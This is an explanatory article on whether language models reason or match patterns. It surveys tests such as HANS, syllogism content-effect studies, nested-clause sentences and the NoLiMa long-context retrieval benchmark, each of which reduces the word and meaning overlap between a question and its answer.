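# Testing whether language models reason or match patterns by reducing the overlap between question and answer

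## Reasoning, pattern matching and overlap

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. These models answer exam questions, write software and prove theorems, but researchers disagree about how they reach correct answers. A model may work through the problem, or it may produce the answer because certain words in the question, or words with similar meanings, tended to appear with that answer in its training text. One type of experiment tries to distinguish these two processes by changing the question so that it has less in common with the answer, while keeping the problem the same.

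### How a model comes to answer questions

The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every word that could follow. Strictly, the units are tokens, which are words or parts of words. During pretraining, the first stage of training, the model makes these predictions over an enormous collection of text. The training procedure adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, so that the token that came next in the text gets a higher probability. To write, the model draws a token according to its probabilities, adds it to the text and predicts again.

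Question answering is a by-product of predicting the next word. Jurafsky and Martin give the question of who wrote *The Origin of Species* as an example. Training text contains many lists of questions with their answers, so "Charles" is a likely continuation, followed by "Darwin". Developers then add instruction tuning, a further round of training on hundreds of thousands of questions and instructions with suitable responses. Many recent models also write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer.

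Another example from the same chapter is the incomplete sentence "The square root of 4 is". A model could correctly continue it with "2" by using a procedure for finding square roots, or because "2" follows those words on many web pages. The difference matters little for the square root of 4, but only the procedure would also give 73 for the square root of 5,329. A shortcut is a cue that yields the right answer without the steps the test is meant to measure.

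A model can take a shortcut even if it was not trained on the test. *LingOly-TOO* (Khouja, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of language puzzles, separates memorisation from knowledge. Memorisation is the use of answers from test problems in the model's training data. Knowledge is information stored in the model's parameters that happens to help. For example, a puzzle may require the solver to derive rules of Welsh from a few translated sentences, which is trivial for a model that can already translate Welsh.

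### Two disputed words

As a working definition, reasoning is reaching an answer by steps that depend on the problem's structure and would still work if its content changed. Pattern matching is reaching an answer by using learned associations between features of the input and output. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) illustrates pattern matching with a student who has studied many worked solutions and can handle a new problem in the same format.

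The definition of reasoning is close to one that Khouja and colleagues attribute to experts, the ability to apply abstract rules to derive new judgments. Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, finds the word much less clearly defined. One survey that Højer examines includes both formal reasoning, which follows rules, and informal reasoning, which relies on intuition and experience, so its definition covers nearly all thinking.

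Højer would rather measure stability. Write κ(·|x) for the probabilities that a model assigns to the next token after a text x, and let t be any change to the text that preserves its logic. The model is approximately invariant if, for every such change,

V(κ(·|x), κ(·|t(x))) ≤ ε

for some small number ε. Here V is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of outcomes. Suppose a model gives "Maria" 0.9 and "Tom" 0.1 as the answer to a question, and 0.6 and 0.4 after a harmless rewording. The distance is 0.3. For a perfectly stable model it would be 0. Comparing test scores before and after a change is a cruder version of the same idea, because a score records only whether each answer was right.

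Højer would reject the word "reasoning" even if the results were perfectly stable. Højer describes a language model as a Markov process, one whose next state depends only on its current state (here, the text in front of it), and argues that "inference", in the statistician's sense of prediction from data, is more accurate. I think this objection is stronger against loose vocabulary than against the models, because the Markov description fits any program that turns a bounded text into next-token probabilities, whatever happens inside it.

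Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, make a similar complaint about pattern matching, which they say most studies discuss without defining precisely. They call two fragments of input functionally equivalent if the training data contain at least k pairs of inputs that differ only in those fragments, and the two inputs in every such pair have the same output. A learner matches patterns when it handles a new input by swapping equivalent fragments until it reaches an input from the training data. The data's coverage is the set of inputs that such swaps can turn into a training input.

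If "sofa" and "couch" are used alike in many training sentences, a pattern-matching model can answer a new question about a sofa when the data contain the same question about a couch. It would then pass a test that swaps the two words, still by matching patterns. Passing a test with one change of content is therefore weaker evidence of reasoning than it seems. The working definition of reasoning requires steps that also work on content the training data do not cover.

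Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, dispute the contrast between reasoning and pattern matching. They compare two problems in which Ali turns around while something is north of him, Chicago in one problem and a painting in the other. Turning doesn't change which way north is, so someone who applies an abstract rule should find both equally easy. But "Chicago" brings to mind a map, while "painting" brings to mind a room, where people seldom think in compass directions. Studdiford and Lupyan argue that people, too, respond to the whole situation, including its content, and that everyday reasoning may consist of matching patterns at several levels of abstraction. They also allow that a person or a model may instead have an abstract ability that shows in only some answers.

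Researchers can still test whether a particular score depends on a particular cue without agreeing on what reasoning is.

### Three kinds of overlap

The target is the output that counts as correct. Lexical overlap is the share of words that two texts have in common, and semantic overlap is how close they are in meaning, whether or not they share words. Here, both terms describe how much the input resembles the target or, when the model has to find a fact in a longer text, how much the question resembles the sentence that contains the target. Neither term refers to overlap between the test item and the training data.

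ROUGE, a family of word-counting scores, is a common measure of lexical overlap. *NoLiMa* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) uses ROUGE-1 precision to measure the share of the question's words that also occur in the relevant text. For example, the sentence "Maria owns a dog" answers the question "Who owns a dog?" with "Maria". It contains three of the question's four words ("owns", "a", "dog"), so the precision is 3/4 = 0.75. ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words instead. The sentence contains two of the question's three pairs, so the score is 2/3, or 0.67.

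If the sentence stood in a chapter of 1,000 words, the share of the chapter's words that match the question would be tiny, although the cue would be as plain as before. Precision avoids this problem because it measures the share of the question's words that appear in the chapter. It has a smaller problem, which is that common words such as "who" and "a" will match in any long chapter, whether or not it contains the cue.

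Now replace the sentence with "Maria feeds her poodle." The precision drops to 0, yet the meaning is still close. To measure closeness of meaning, researchers represent words or whole texts as embeddings, which are lists of numbers. In an earlier draft of their textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) introduce the idea by counting how often other words appear near a given word. Suppose that in some small collection of text the neighbours "leash", "fur" and "vet" appear 2, 2 and 1 times near "dog", 1, 2 and 2 times near "poodle", and 0, 0 and 3 times near "bill". The standard comparison is the cosine of the angle between two such lists:

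cos(A, B) = (A · B) / (‖A‖ ‖B‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds the products. The bottom multiplies the lengths of the two lists, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For "dog" and "poodle" the top is 2×1 + 2×2 + 1×2 = 8. Both lengths are √9 = 3, so the cosine is 8/9, or about 0.89. For "dog" and "bill" it is 3/9, or about 0.33. Modern embeddings have far more entries, which are values learned by a neural network instead of counts, but the formula is the same.

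A cosine can range from −1 to 1, though for text embeddings it usually falls between 0 and 1 (*Focusing on Students, not Machines*, 2025). It measures similarity of meaning only roughly. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), two long, nearly identical sentences had a cosine of 0.96, and negating one of them raised it to 0.98. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) reviews work reporting that unrelated texts can also have large cosines and that longer texts tend to have higher cosines with one another. A low cosine is useful evidence that an easy association is missing, but there is no fixed value below which semantic overlap disappears.

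Similarity to the training data is harder to measure. Contamination is the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data. *Uncertainty-based Debiasing and Unlearning for Decontamination* (2026) distinguishes exact contamination, where the item appears word for word, from syntactic contamination, where it is paraphrased or superficially altered in some other way. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) cites experiments in which approximate copies of test items raised scores almost as much as clean training material from the same field.

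A public test is difficult to keep out of training data. People copy new benchmarks into code repositories, discussion forums and derived datasets, as *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) describes, and developers then collect those pages with the rest of the web. Outsiders often cannot check whether a model was trained on a test, because the companies behind closed models do not disclose their training data, as *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) stresses. Some detection methods therefore examine the model's behaviour. One, which *LastingBench* (2025) summarises, pairs each test item with a similar new one and checks whether the model is markedly more confident on the original.

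The kinds of overlap vary independently. The poodle question shares no words with its answer, and that would remain true if someone posted both online and a developer trained a model on the page. A question too new to be in any training data can still reveal its answer through shared words.

### Four kinds of control

A controlled input is a test item that researchers have changed to remove a specific shortcut, reverse it or make it uninformative. A program could answer "Who owns a dog?" by finding the sentence that shares the most words with the question and returning the name in it, guessing when there is a tie. The table shows how this program does on four versions of a two-sentence text, where the right answer is always Maria.

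| Version | Text | ROUGE-1 precision, Maria's sentence | ROUGE-1 precision, Tom's sentence | The program's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Maria owns a dog. Tom paid his bill. | 0.75 | 0 | Right |
| Cue removed | Maria feeds her poodle. Tom paid his bill. | 0 | 0 | Right half the time |
| Cue points to the wrong answer | Maria feeds her poodle. Tom owns a painting of a dog. | 0 | 0.75 | Wrong |
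| Cue uninformative | Maria owns a dog. Tom owns a painting of a dog. | 0.75 | 0.75 | Right half the time |

The program scores at chance when the cue is removed and below chance when the cue points to Tom, so reversing the cue makes reliance on word matching much easier to spot. Reversing it is also a harsher test, because a distracting sentence can mislead even a solver who mostly works the problem out.

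Each change addresses only the shortcut the researchers had in mind. Even without shared words, a model can still use a learned association to connect "poodle" with "dog". Modarressi and colleagues call this associative reasoning, but under the working definitions above it could equally count as pattern matching.

Random assignment can also make cues uninformative. Modarressi and colleagues draw their characters' names at random, so that no name goes with any particular fact. Chang and colleagues randomly generate even the rules of their artificial tasks, which leaves a model no outside regularity to exploit. Obfuscation also makes cues uninformative by replacing names or spellings while leaving the problem and its solution steps intact, so that the model's associations with the old names don't help.

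The remaining control leaves the items unchanged and measures how well the shortcut performs on its own. It uses an input-only baseline, a simple predictor that receives only surface features of the input, like the word-matching program. In *From Five Dimensions to Many*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) had models predict people's questionnaire answers from personality ratings, and they built a baseline from semantic similarity. A text-matching model scored how closely each personality statement resembled each target question, and the baseline used those scores as fixed weights in a simple sum that predicted the answers. If a baseline like this does about as well as the language model, the test gives little reason to think the model is doing more than matching surface features.

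In a related check, Khouja and colleagues keep the language model but delete the information it needs to solve the puzzle. Any right answers must then come from guessing, knowledge or memorisation.

### The score gap and what a change must preserve

The score gap is accuracy on the original items minus accuracy on the controlled items. A model that correctly answers 80 of 100 original items and 60 of their 100 controlled versions has a gap of 20 percentage points. The gap alone is not enough to determine why accuracy fell, because the controlled items may also be harder to read.

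The subtraction makes sense only if the steps that solve the original also solve the controlled version. Changing "poodle" to "pet" in the example would lower the semantic overlap but make the item unusable, because the text would no longer establish who owns a dog.

Disguising a language can also damage a puzzle in less obvious ways. Khouja and colleagues discuss a puzzle about the Turkish suffix meaning "without", which takes one of four forms depending on the last vowel of the word before it. After e or i it is -siz, after o or u -suz, after ö or ü -süz, and after a or ı -sız. The vowels in each pair have similar tongue positions and lip shapes, which makes the rule discoverable. Shuffling the vowels freely would break up the pairs and make the puzzle much harder, and possibly unsolvable. Khouja and colleagues therefore allow only whole pairs to be swapped.

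## Inference problems in which the wording points to the wrong answer

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis, meaning that the hypothesis must be true whenever the premise is. By 2019 several programs did well on MNLI, a standard collection of such sentence pairs written by online workers. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that these programs relied on words shared by the two sentences. Their paper, *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, introduced HANS, a test on which that method would fail.

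### Shared words without entailment

McCoy and colleagues describe three shortcuts, which they call heuristics. Each is a special case of the one before.

- **Lexical overlap:** assume that a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words.
- **Subsequence:** assume that it entails any unbroken run of its words. "The doctor near the actor danced" contains "the actor danced", but it was the doctor who danced.
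- **Constituent:** assume that it entails any complete grammatical unit inside it. "If the artist slept, the actor ran" contains the clause "the artist slept", which may be false.

The premise "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the doctor" but not "The doctor paid the actor." Both hypotheses use only words from the premise, so both have a ROUGE-1 precision of 1. Counting pairs of neighbouring words doesn't separate them either, because each hypothesis shares two of its four pairs with the premise. To tell them apart, a reader has to notice that "was" and "by" make the actor the one who paid.

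MNLI gave a program trained on it little reason to abandon the lexical overlap shortcut. Among the training pairs in which the premise contained every word of the hypothesis, 2,158 supported the shortcut and 261 contradicted it, so it was right 89% of the time. Of the 261 exceptions, 133 had a negation in the premise only, and a program could handle those by learning a second shortcut about the word "not" instead of abandoning the first.

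HANS contains 30,000 pairs, 1,000 from each of 30 sentence templates. The premise entails the hypothesis in half of them, so guessing would score 50%. McCoy and colleagues chose nouns and verbs that stay plausible together when subject and object are swapped, so that a program could not reject a hypothesis for being absurd. They tested four programs trained on MNLI, including BERT, an early pretrained language model. The table gives accuracy in percent.

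| Program | MNLI | HANS, entailed | Not entailed: lexical overlap | Not entailed: subsequence | Not entailed: constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 72 | 97–100 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| ESIM | 77 | 98–100 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| SPINN | 67 | 93–96 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| BERT | 84 | 95–99 | 16 | 4 | 16 |

BERT averaged about 55% on HANS, close to what random guessing would give. Splitting the results by correct answer shows that it labeled almost every pair "entailment" rather than guessing. It scored 0% on pairs that only swapped subject and object, such as "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor".

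The pairs were also hard for people. Online workers got 76% right, and three trained linguists got 97%. But the workers did about equally well on entailed pairs (75%) and non-entailed pairs (77%), so shared words did not explain their mistakes.

McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training data, and BERT's accuracy on HANS rose to 100% in every category. BERT might have memorised the templates, so they repeated the training with some templates left out. The results were mixed. In one run, BERT saw passive premises only in pairs without entailment, and it then scored 0% on passive premises that did entail their hypotheses, apparently because it had replaced one shortcut with another. Much of the original failure therefore came from the training data, but removing one shortcut did not guarantee that BERT would learn the rule.

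### Belief against logic

A large language model learns from a far wider range of text than MNLI, and it also learns facts about the world from that text. This knowledge can mislead it in a logic problem. A syllogism is an argument with two premises and a conclusion, and it is valid if the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are. Four examples used in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2025) illustrate that validity doesn't depend on whether the conclusion is in fact true.

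| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | All birds have feathers. Robins are birds. So robins have feathers. | All mammals walk. Whales are mammals. So whales walk. |
| Invalid | All flowers need water. Roses need water. So roses are flowers. | All insects need oxygen. Mice need oxygen. So mice are insects. |

Belief and logic lead to the same answers about the robins and the mice, but to different answers about the whales and the roses. Psychologists have long known that people do worse when the two conflict, which is called a content effect. In a 1983 experiment by Evans, Barston and Pollard, participants accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90% of the time.

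In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022), Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues looked for the same effect in models. They later extended the work to five models, including Chinchilla, GPT-3.5 and versions of PaLM 2, and to almost a thousand people. They used three tasks, with new problems written to avoid contamination. In the easiest task, the solver completes a sentence such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then" with one of two comparisons, and must accept the false premise. People and models both did well, and content had no significant effect on accuracy.

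For the second task, Lampinen and colleagues wrote syllogisms in groups of four. Each group used the same three nouns, so that particular words could not favour one condition. They also made nonsense versions with invented nouns. People and all five models were significantly more accurate when belief and logic agreed. The main error was accepting an argument because its conclusion was believable. Answers from Chinchilla and the smaller PaLM 2 model depended more on belief than on validity, while GPT-3.5 and the larger PaLM 2 models accepted most valid arguments but also many invalid ones.

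In the third task, the Wason selection task, the solver sees four cards, such as D, F, 3 and 7, and is given the rule that if a card has a D on one side, it has a 3 on the other. The solver must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule. The right choice is D and 7, because only those two could reveal a D without a 3. Most people pick D and 3. People do better with familiar rules, such as the rule that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21.

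Lampinen and colleagues asked for exactly two cards, so random choice would succeed 17% of the time. Their regression for the first group of participants implies about 6% correct on a typical arbitrary rule and 15% on a typical realistic one. Only the slowest 15% of participants beat chance, and only on realistic rules. The models also did better on realistic rules, although for two of the five the difference was not significant at the usual threshold.

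The published version, *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (2024), gives more weight to the differences between people and models. The large models beat most people on the card task and made different errors. They were less likely than people to choose the two cards named in the rule and more likely to choose a card like F, to which the rule doesn't apply.

The accuracies also depended on how Lampinen and colleagues scored the models. They compared the probabilities of fixed answers, after correcting for how likely each answer was without the question. Without that correction, several models classified every syllogism as valid. The content effect remained in the models whose answers still varied, so its direction is more reliable than its size.

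Invented categories can keep prior beliefs from influencing the answer. PrOntoQA (Saparov and He, 2022) generates chains of statements about imaginary categories and asks whether a conclusion follows. The models of the time could usually take a single step correctly, even in an imaginary world, but they had trouble choosing among several possible steps. Researchers using familiar categories could easily confuse this failure with belief bias.

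Later work has found content effects in more settings. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) reviews work in which models chose plausible conclusions over valid ones in multiple-choice syllogisms. It also reviews work that found content effects across the rules of propositional logic, the logic of words like "and", "or" and "if".

In December 2025 Poddar and colleagues reported on 14 models. They wrote 40 syllogisms and made three variants of each, one with nonsense words, one with the premises reversed and one with both changes. Twelve models were more accurate when belief and logic agreed. The gap averaged 10.8 percentage points, but it was under 2 for the best models and 46.9 at its largest.

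The larger gaps are hard to interpret because Poddar and colleagues counted nonsense conclusions as unbelievable. Their totals imply that 64 of the 82 items on which belief and logic "agree" are invalid, compared with 20 of the 78 on which they "conflict". A program that always answered "invalid" would score 78% on the first set and 26% on the second, a 52-point gap unrelated to belief. Some of the weaker models may just have answered "invalid" too often. The small gaps among the best models are more convincing, because a model that gets nearly everything right can't have a strong bias toward answering "invalid".

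SemEval 2026 Task 11, a competition, avoided the problem by balancing its 960 syllogisms across the four combinations of validity and believability (*FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11*, 2026). Its score rewarded high accuracy and a small content effect. One team found a large content effect in Qwen 3 4B, a small model (*UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, 2026). The model was more useful when it only translated each argument into logical notation and a theorem prover, a program that checks proofs mechanically, judged whether it was valid. The team also warned that the competition score was so sensitive that it could penalise accurate systems for what might be noise. For stronger models, the gap of under 2 points from December 2025 remains the better guide to the size of the content effect.

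### Nested sentences with unlikely meanings

Belief can also affect how a model reads a sentence, before it judges whether an argument is valid. In "The cat that the dog that the boy saw chased meowed", the nouns come first and their verbs follow in reverse order, so the boy saw the dog, the dog chased the cat, and the cat meowed. A reader who loses track can still guess that the dog did the chasing, from knowing that dogs chase cats.

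Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025), in *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, removed that help. They wrote 360 sentences with one to six nested clauses. Half describe likely events. In the other half, each noun has a verb that suits a different noun. For example, a mailman seats a waiter, who delivers mail. The 9,720 questions range from easy ones, such as who chased the cat, to hard ones about the chain of events that led to an action. Madhusudan and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, as well as reasoning versions of the three models, which write a chain of thought before answering.

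Without a chain of thought, the models' accuracy fell from about 80% with one nested clause to between 24% and 52% with six. Accuracy on likely and unlikely sentences was similar at the first two levels of nesting and diverged from the third on. The gap was widest for questions about what someone did, where these models averaged 78.8% on likely sentences and 51.2% on unlikely ones. Claude's detailed results, in percent, are less uniform.

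| Questions | Nested clauses | Direct answer: likely | Direct answer: unlikely | With reasoning: likely | With reasoning: unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 | 99.2 | 95.4 | 100.0 | 99.2 |
| Easy | 6 | 80.9 | 43.0 | 94.6 | 91.9 |
| Medium | 1 | 95.7 | 95.0 | 94.2 | 82.5 |
| Medium | 6 | 55.7 | 57.4 | 84.1 | 71.0 |
| Hard | 1 | 44.5 | 51.2 | 73.3 | 58.3 |
| Hard | 6 | 18.0 | 15.6 | 58.8 | 60.8 |

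On the easy questions, Claude's gap grew from 4 points to 38, and reasoning nearly closed it. On the medium questions, which include counting the people or things in the sentence, Claude had almost no gap without reasoning, but one appeared when it reasoned. Some of the written reasoning shows models reaching the right count and then rejecting it.

Madhusudan and colleagues emphasise a median gap of 26.8 points for Claude. This is hard to reconcile with their accuracy table, where 14 of the 18 gaps without reasoning are under 9 points. The growing gap on easy questions is better evidence that Claude relied on likely meanings when the grammar became difficult.

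Even that evidence is weak in one respect, because the two sets of sentences share a grammatical structure but not their vocabulary. Unlikely sentences contain strings such as "sprayed at trumpeted at echolocated roared", which are awkward to divide into verbs regardless of their meaning. The odd verbs themselves may cause some of the gap. A fairer comparison would pair the same verbs with different nouns, which Madhusudan and colleagues considered but found too difficult at this scale.

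### Addition written as a sentence

Likely meanings can help a model with the nested sentences, but they are of no use in the task De Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues (2025) designed in *Semantic Deception*. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a new symbol to every digit and to the plus and equals signs, followed by a sum in those symbols. One dictionary turned 34825 + 6071 into "what is the capital of France, answer in one word". The model was supposed to translate the sentence back into digits and answer 40,896, not "Paris".

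The five sums stayed the same while the symbols became more distracting. The symbols were strings of random letters at the first level and unrelated words at the second. At the third level the words formed a statement, at the fourth a request for a longer text, and at the fifth a question with a short answer. De Leeuw and colleagues ran each sum ten times per level. The table shows the percentage of all answers that gave the correct sum.

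| Model | Letter strings | Unrelated words | Statement | Longer request | Short question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94 | 90 | 82 | 60 | 40 |
| o1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 94 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 94 | 88 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96 | 90 | 82 | 60 | 40 |

Models rarely answered the disguised question. DeepSeek-R1 did so in 10% of its attempts at the last level and o1 in 6%, while GPT-4o always tried to add. GPT-4o therefore made its errors while translating or adding, after it had recognised the task. De Leeuw and colleagues call this a hidden effect of meaning.

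Its size is uncertain. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 have identical scores at four of the five levels, which may be a mistake in the published table. Each level also contains only five sentences, so one unusually difficult sentence could lower a score by 20 points, and running the same sentences ten times doesn't make them more varied. A likely example at the last level is the sentence ending in "three six nine", where "three" stands for 0 and "six" stands for 4, which a person would probably also take a while to work out.

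De Leeuw and colleagues conclude that language models have no genuine reasoning abilities. They also conclude that a chain of thought may make matters worse, because only the two reasoning models ever answered the disguised question. Neither claim fits their results well, because the reasoning model o1 made three errors in 250 attempts and had to use the dictionary to get the other sums right. The study shows that misleading meanings disrupted some models from late 2024 and early 2025. Researchers have also used misleading names in planning problems, which have much longer solutions.

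### If people make the same mistakes

Lampinen and colleagues object to using content effects as proof that models don't reason. They argue that critics who do so assume that reasoning means manipulating symbols without regard to their meaning. People fail that standard too. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that abstract reasoning may be a matter of degree and sensitive to content in both people and models. Studdiford and Lupyan defend a similar view of everyday reasoning.

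The human results show that a content effect on some problems is compatible with reasoning on others, which is a good reply to the claim that models never reason. But a person or model that accepts the argument about roses because roses are flowers has not derived the conclusion from the premises, and so has not reasoned to that answer by the working definition.

Nonsense problems are a better test of whether a model can reason in this sense at all, because belief can neither help nor hurt. In the experiments of Lampinen and colleagues, the PaLM 2 models distinguished valid from invalid nonsense syllogisms fairly well, while Chinchilla and GPT-3.5 tended to call all of them valid. Two models can thus show similar belief bias but differ in how much logic they use when belief doesn't favor either answer.

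People and models may also make similar errors for different reasons. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the models' bias may come from copying faulty human arguments in their training text, or from learning that believable statements usually come next, as they do in most writing. A person can have the same bias without having learned to predict text.

Comparing models with people is most useful for separating misleading problems from merely difficult ones. People also found the HANS sentences hard but did not make the errors that the shortcut predicts, which strengthened the case against the models. The nested-sentence study tested 24 people, three for each of eight sentences, which is too few to make this distinction. Plausibility helped them at some levels and hurt them at another. De Leeuw and colleagues tested no people, so it is unclear how much of GPT-4o's decline a careful person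 would share.

Poddar and colleagues have the opposite worry about the strongest models. They see the near-perfect logic of some models as a sign that these systems are becoming formal reasoners and thinking less like people. If so, resembling people and reasoning well are different goals, and a model can move toward one while moving away from the other.

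## Finding a fact that shares no words with the question

NoLiMa, a 2025 test by Modarressi and colleagues, measures whether a model can find the relevant sentence in a long text when the question and that sentence share almost no words. HANS, by contrast, kept the words that its two sentences shared and made them misleading.

### The needle and the haystack

NoLiMa modifies a popular test called the needle in a haystack. A researcher hides one sentence, the needle, in a long unrelated text, the haystack, and asks a language model a question that only the needle answers. In Greg Kamradt's 2023 version, the needle begins "The best thing to do in San Francisco is", and the question is "What is the best thing to do in San Francisco?" Nine of the question's ten words occur in the needle, so a word processor's search function would help a lot in finding it.

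Language models can easily find repeated words because their attention mechanism weights each earlier token by how well it fits what the model is currently processing.

One NoLiMa needle is "Actually, Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House." The question is "Which character has been to Dresden?" The opera house is in Dresden, so the answer is Yuki. A two-step version asks about Saxony, the German state that contains Dresden. The only word the needle shares with the Dresden question is "to", which gives a ROUGE-1 precision of 1/6, or 0.17. NoLiMa's average is 0.069, compared with 0.905 for the standard needle test.

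The haystacks are excerpts from books, which might mention a trip to Germany or contain a word close in meaning to "Dresden". Modarressi and colleagues therefore used embeddings to search the excerpts for words similar to those in the questions, and had a language model flag passages that could pass for an answer. They checked the results by hand and removed the problematic text.

The test has 58 pairs of questions and needles. Each needle goes at 26 positions in each of five haystacks, which makes 58 × 5 × 26 = 7,540 trials at every text length.

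### Failure that depends on length

Modarressi and colleagues tested 13 models whose developers advertised support for at least 128,000 tokens. In texts of under 1,000 tokens the models did well, and GPT-4o answered 99.3% of the questions correctly. At 32,000 tokens, about the length of a novella, its score fell to 69.7%, and 11 of the 13 models scored less than half of what they had on the short texts.

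The short-text scores indicate that GPT-4o had learned where the Semper Opera House is and could connect it to a question about Dresden. The question and the needle were the same in the longer texts, so the failure at 32,000 tokens was not due to a lack of knowledge or a general inability to connect the opera house to its city.

To see whether the missing words were responsible, Modarressi and colleagues put some back. When the question asked directly who lives next to the Semper Opera House, accuracy stayed high in long texts. It also rose when they turned the original question into a multiple-choice one, because the options included the name Yuki, which occurs in the needle. (The options also make a lucky guess more likely, so the direct question is the cleaner comparison.)

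Modarressi and colleagues then added a decoy elsewhere in the haystack, a sentence that shared the word "Dresden" with the question but had nothing to do with any character's travels. The models did considerably worse, as one would expect if a literal match attracts attention whether or not it is relevant. The researchers conclude that attention has more trouble locating information in long texts when literal matches are absent. Models that write a chain of thought also struggled with the long texts.

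### Newer models

Scores from 2026 vary widely. *MiniCPM-SALA* (2026) introduced an open model of the same name that scored 54.5% on NoLiMa at 32,000 tokens and 23.9% at 128,000. Four other open models in the same comparison scored between 3.8% and 43.4% at 32,000 tokens. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) tested a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, whose NoLiMa score fell from 30.6% at 4,000 tokens to 4.0% at 32,000. Its accuracy on a more conventional question-answering task fell only from 85.2% to 75.4%. The low starting score on NoLiMa may partly reflect missing knowledge, since a model that doesn't associate the Semper Opera House with Dresden will fail at any length.

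In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (October 2026), Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues adapted two of NoLiMa's groups of needles, one about a vegan and one about someone who is lactose intolerant. For the vegan, the one-step question asks who cannot eat fish-based meals. The two-step question asks who cannot eat Brandade, and answering it requires knowing that Brandade is a salt cod dish. The haystacks ranged from 10,000 to a million characters. The table shows accuracy in percent when the models had to give only the answer.

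| Model | One step, 10,000 characters | One step, 700,000 | Two steps, 10,000 | Two steps, 700,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 94 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100 | 94 | 100 | 88 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 100 | 69 | 75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 56 | 88 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 | 100 | 100 | 31 |

Each figure rests on only 16 tests, so one answer changes a score by about 6 points. GPT-5 was almost perfect at roughly 170,000 tokens, five times the length at which GPT-4o had lost 30 points on the original test. The two tests are not equally hard, though, because the adaptation uses a small part of the original. Gemini 2.5 Flash is the clearest case of a model doing worse when a long text is combined with an extra step. Gemini 3 Flash missed about a third of the two-step questions in the shortest texts and did no worse in the long ones, so length can't explain its errors.

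Some of those errors may come from having to answer without reasoning first. Banerjee and colleagues also compared a prompt that asked for up to three sentences of reasoning with one that asked the model to cite the lines supporting its answer. Accuracy with the reasoning prompt was higher by an average of 27 points on two-step questions and 8.5 points on one-step questions. Part of the benefit came from dropping the citations, since the two-step gain shrank to 12 points when the models had to both reason and cite. Reasoning may help more on two-step questions because a model that first writes "Brandade contains cod" only has the easier one-step question left to answer.

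Models also lose accuracy in long texts for reasons other than a lack of shared words. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, tested 26 models, including several leading ones from 2026, on a retrieval task with eight needles in each text. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 85.0 over lengths up to 128,000 tokens and 49.7 over lengths up to a million. NoLiMa's special contribution is the comparison with and without literal matches, since a decline with length alone would be weak evidence about word matching.

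### The association that remains

"Semper Opera House" and "Dresden" share no words, but they appear together on many web pages. A model can learn to associate them, just as it can associate "poodle" with "dog", so it can answer correctly without reasoning. NoLiMa removes most of the lexical overlap but leaves much of the semantic overlap.

In *CoRA-Bench*, Pardawala, Sukhani and colleagues (2026) tested search programs on texts of about 128,600 tokens, in which they hid all 58 of NoLiMa's needles. Each program had to choose 64,000 tokens to keep, so choosing at random would keep the needle about half the time.

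- A program that ranked passages by the words they shared with the question kept the needle in 46.7% of cases.
- A program that compared embeddings kept it in 90.8%.

Word matching therefore did no better than chance, which confirms that Modarressi and colleagues removed word overlap as a cue, as they intended. But similarity of meaning was still a strong cue. The embedding program ranks passages only by how close their embeddings are to the question's, without inferring who has been to Dresden.

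Keeping half the text is a lenient criterion, though, and finding the right half is much easier than naming Yuki. Pardawala and colleagues gave the selected texts to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model, with its chain of thought switched off. It answered 0.6% of the questions correctly from the full text and 2.6% from the half that the embedding program had chosen. It answered 27.4% correctly with a filter that ranked passages and also deleted irrelevant sentences within them. Most of these texts contained the association, but the model usually failed to use it.

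Banerjee and colleagues set search programs a stricter task. In their longest haystack, which had 5,671 lines, they counted how many top-ranked lines a program had to return to include the needle in every test. For one-step questions, the embedding program needed 104 lines and the word-matching program needed 307. Since 307 lines are only about 5% of the text, a few shared words must still have helped with these items. A reranker, a language model trained to judge how relevant a passage is to a question, ranked the needle first every time.

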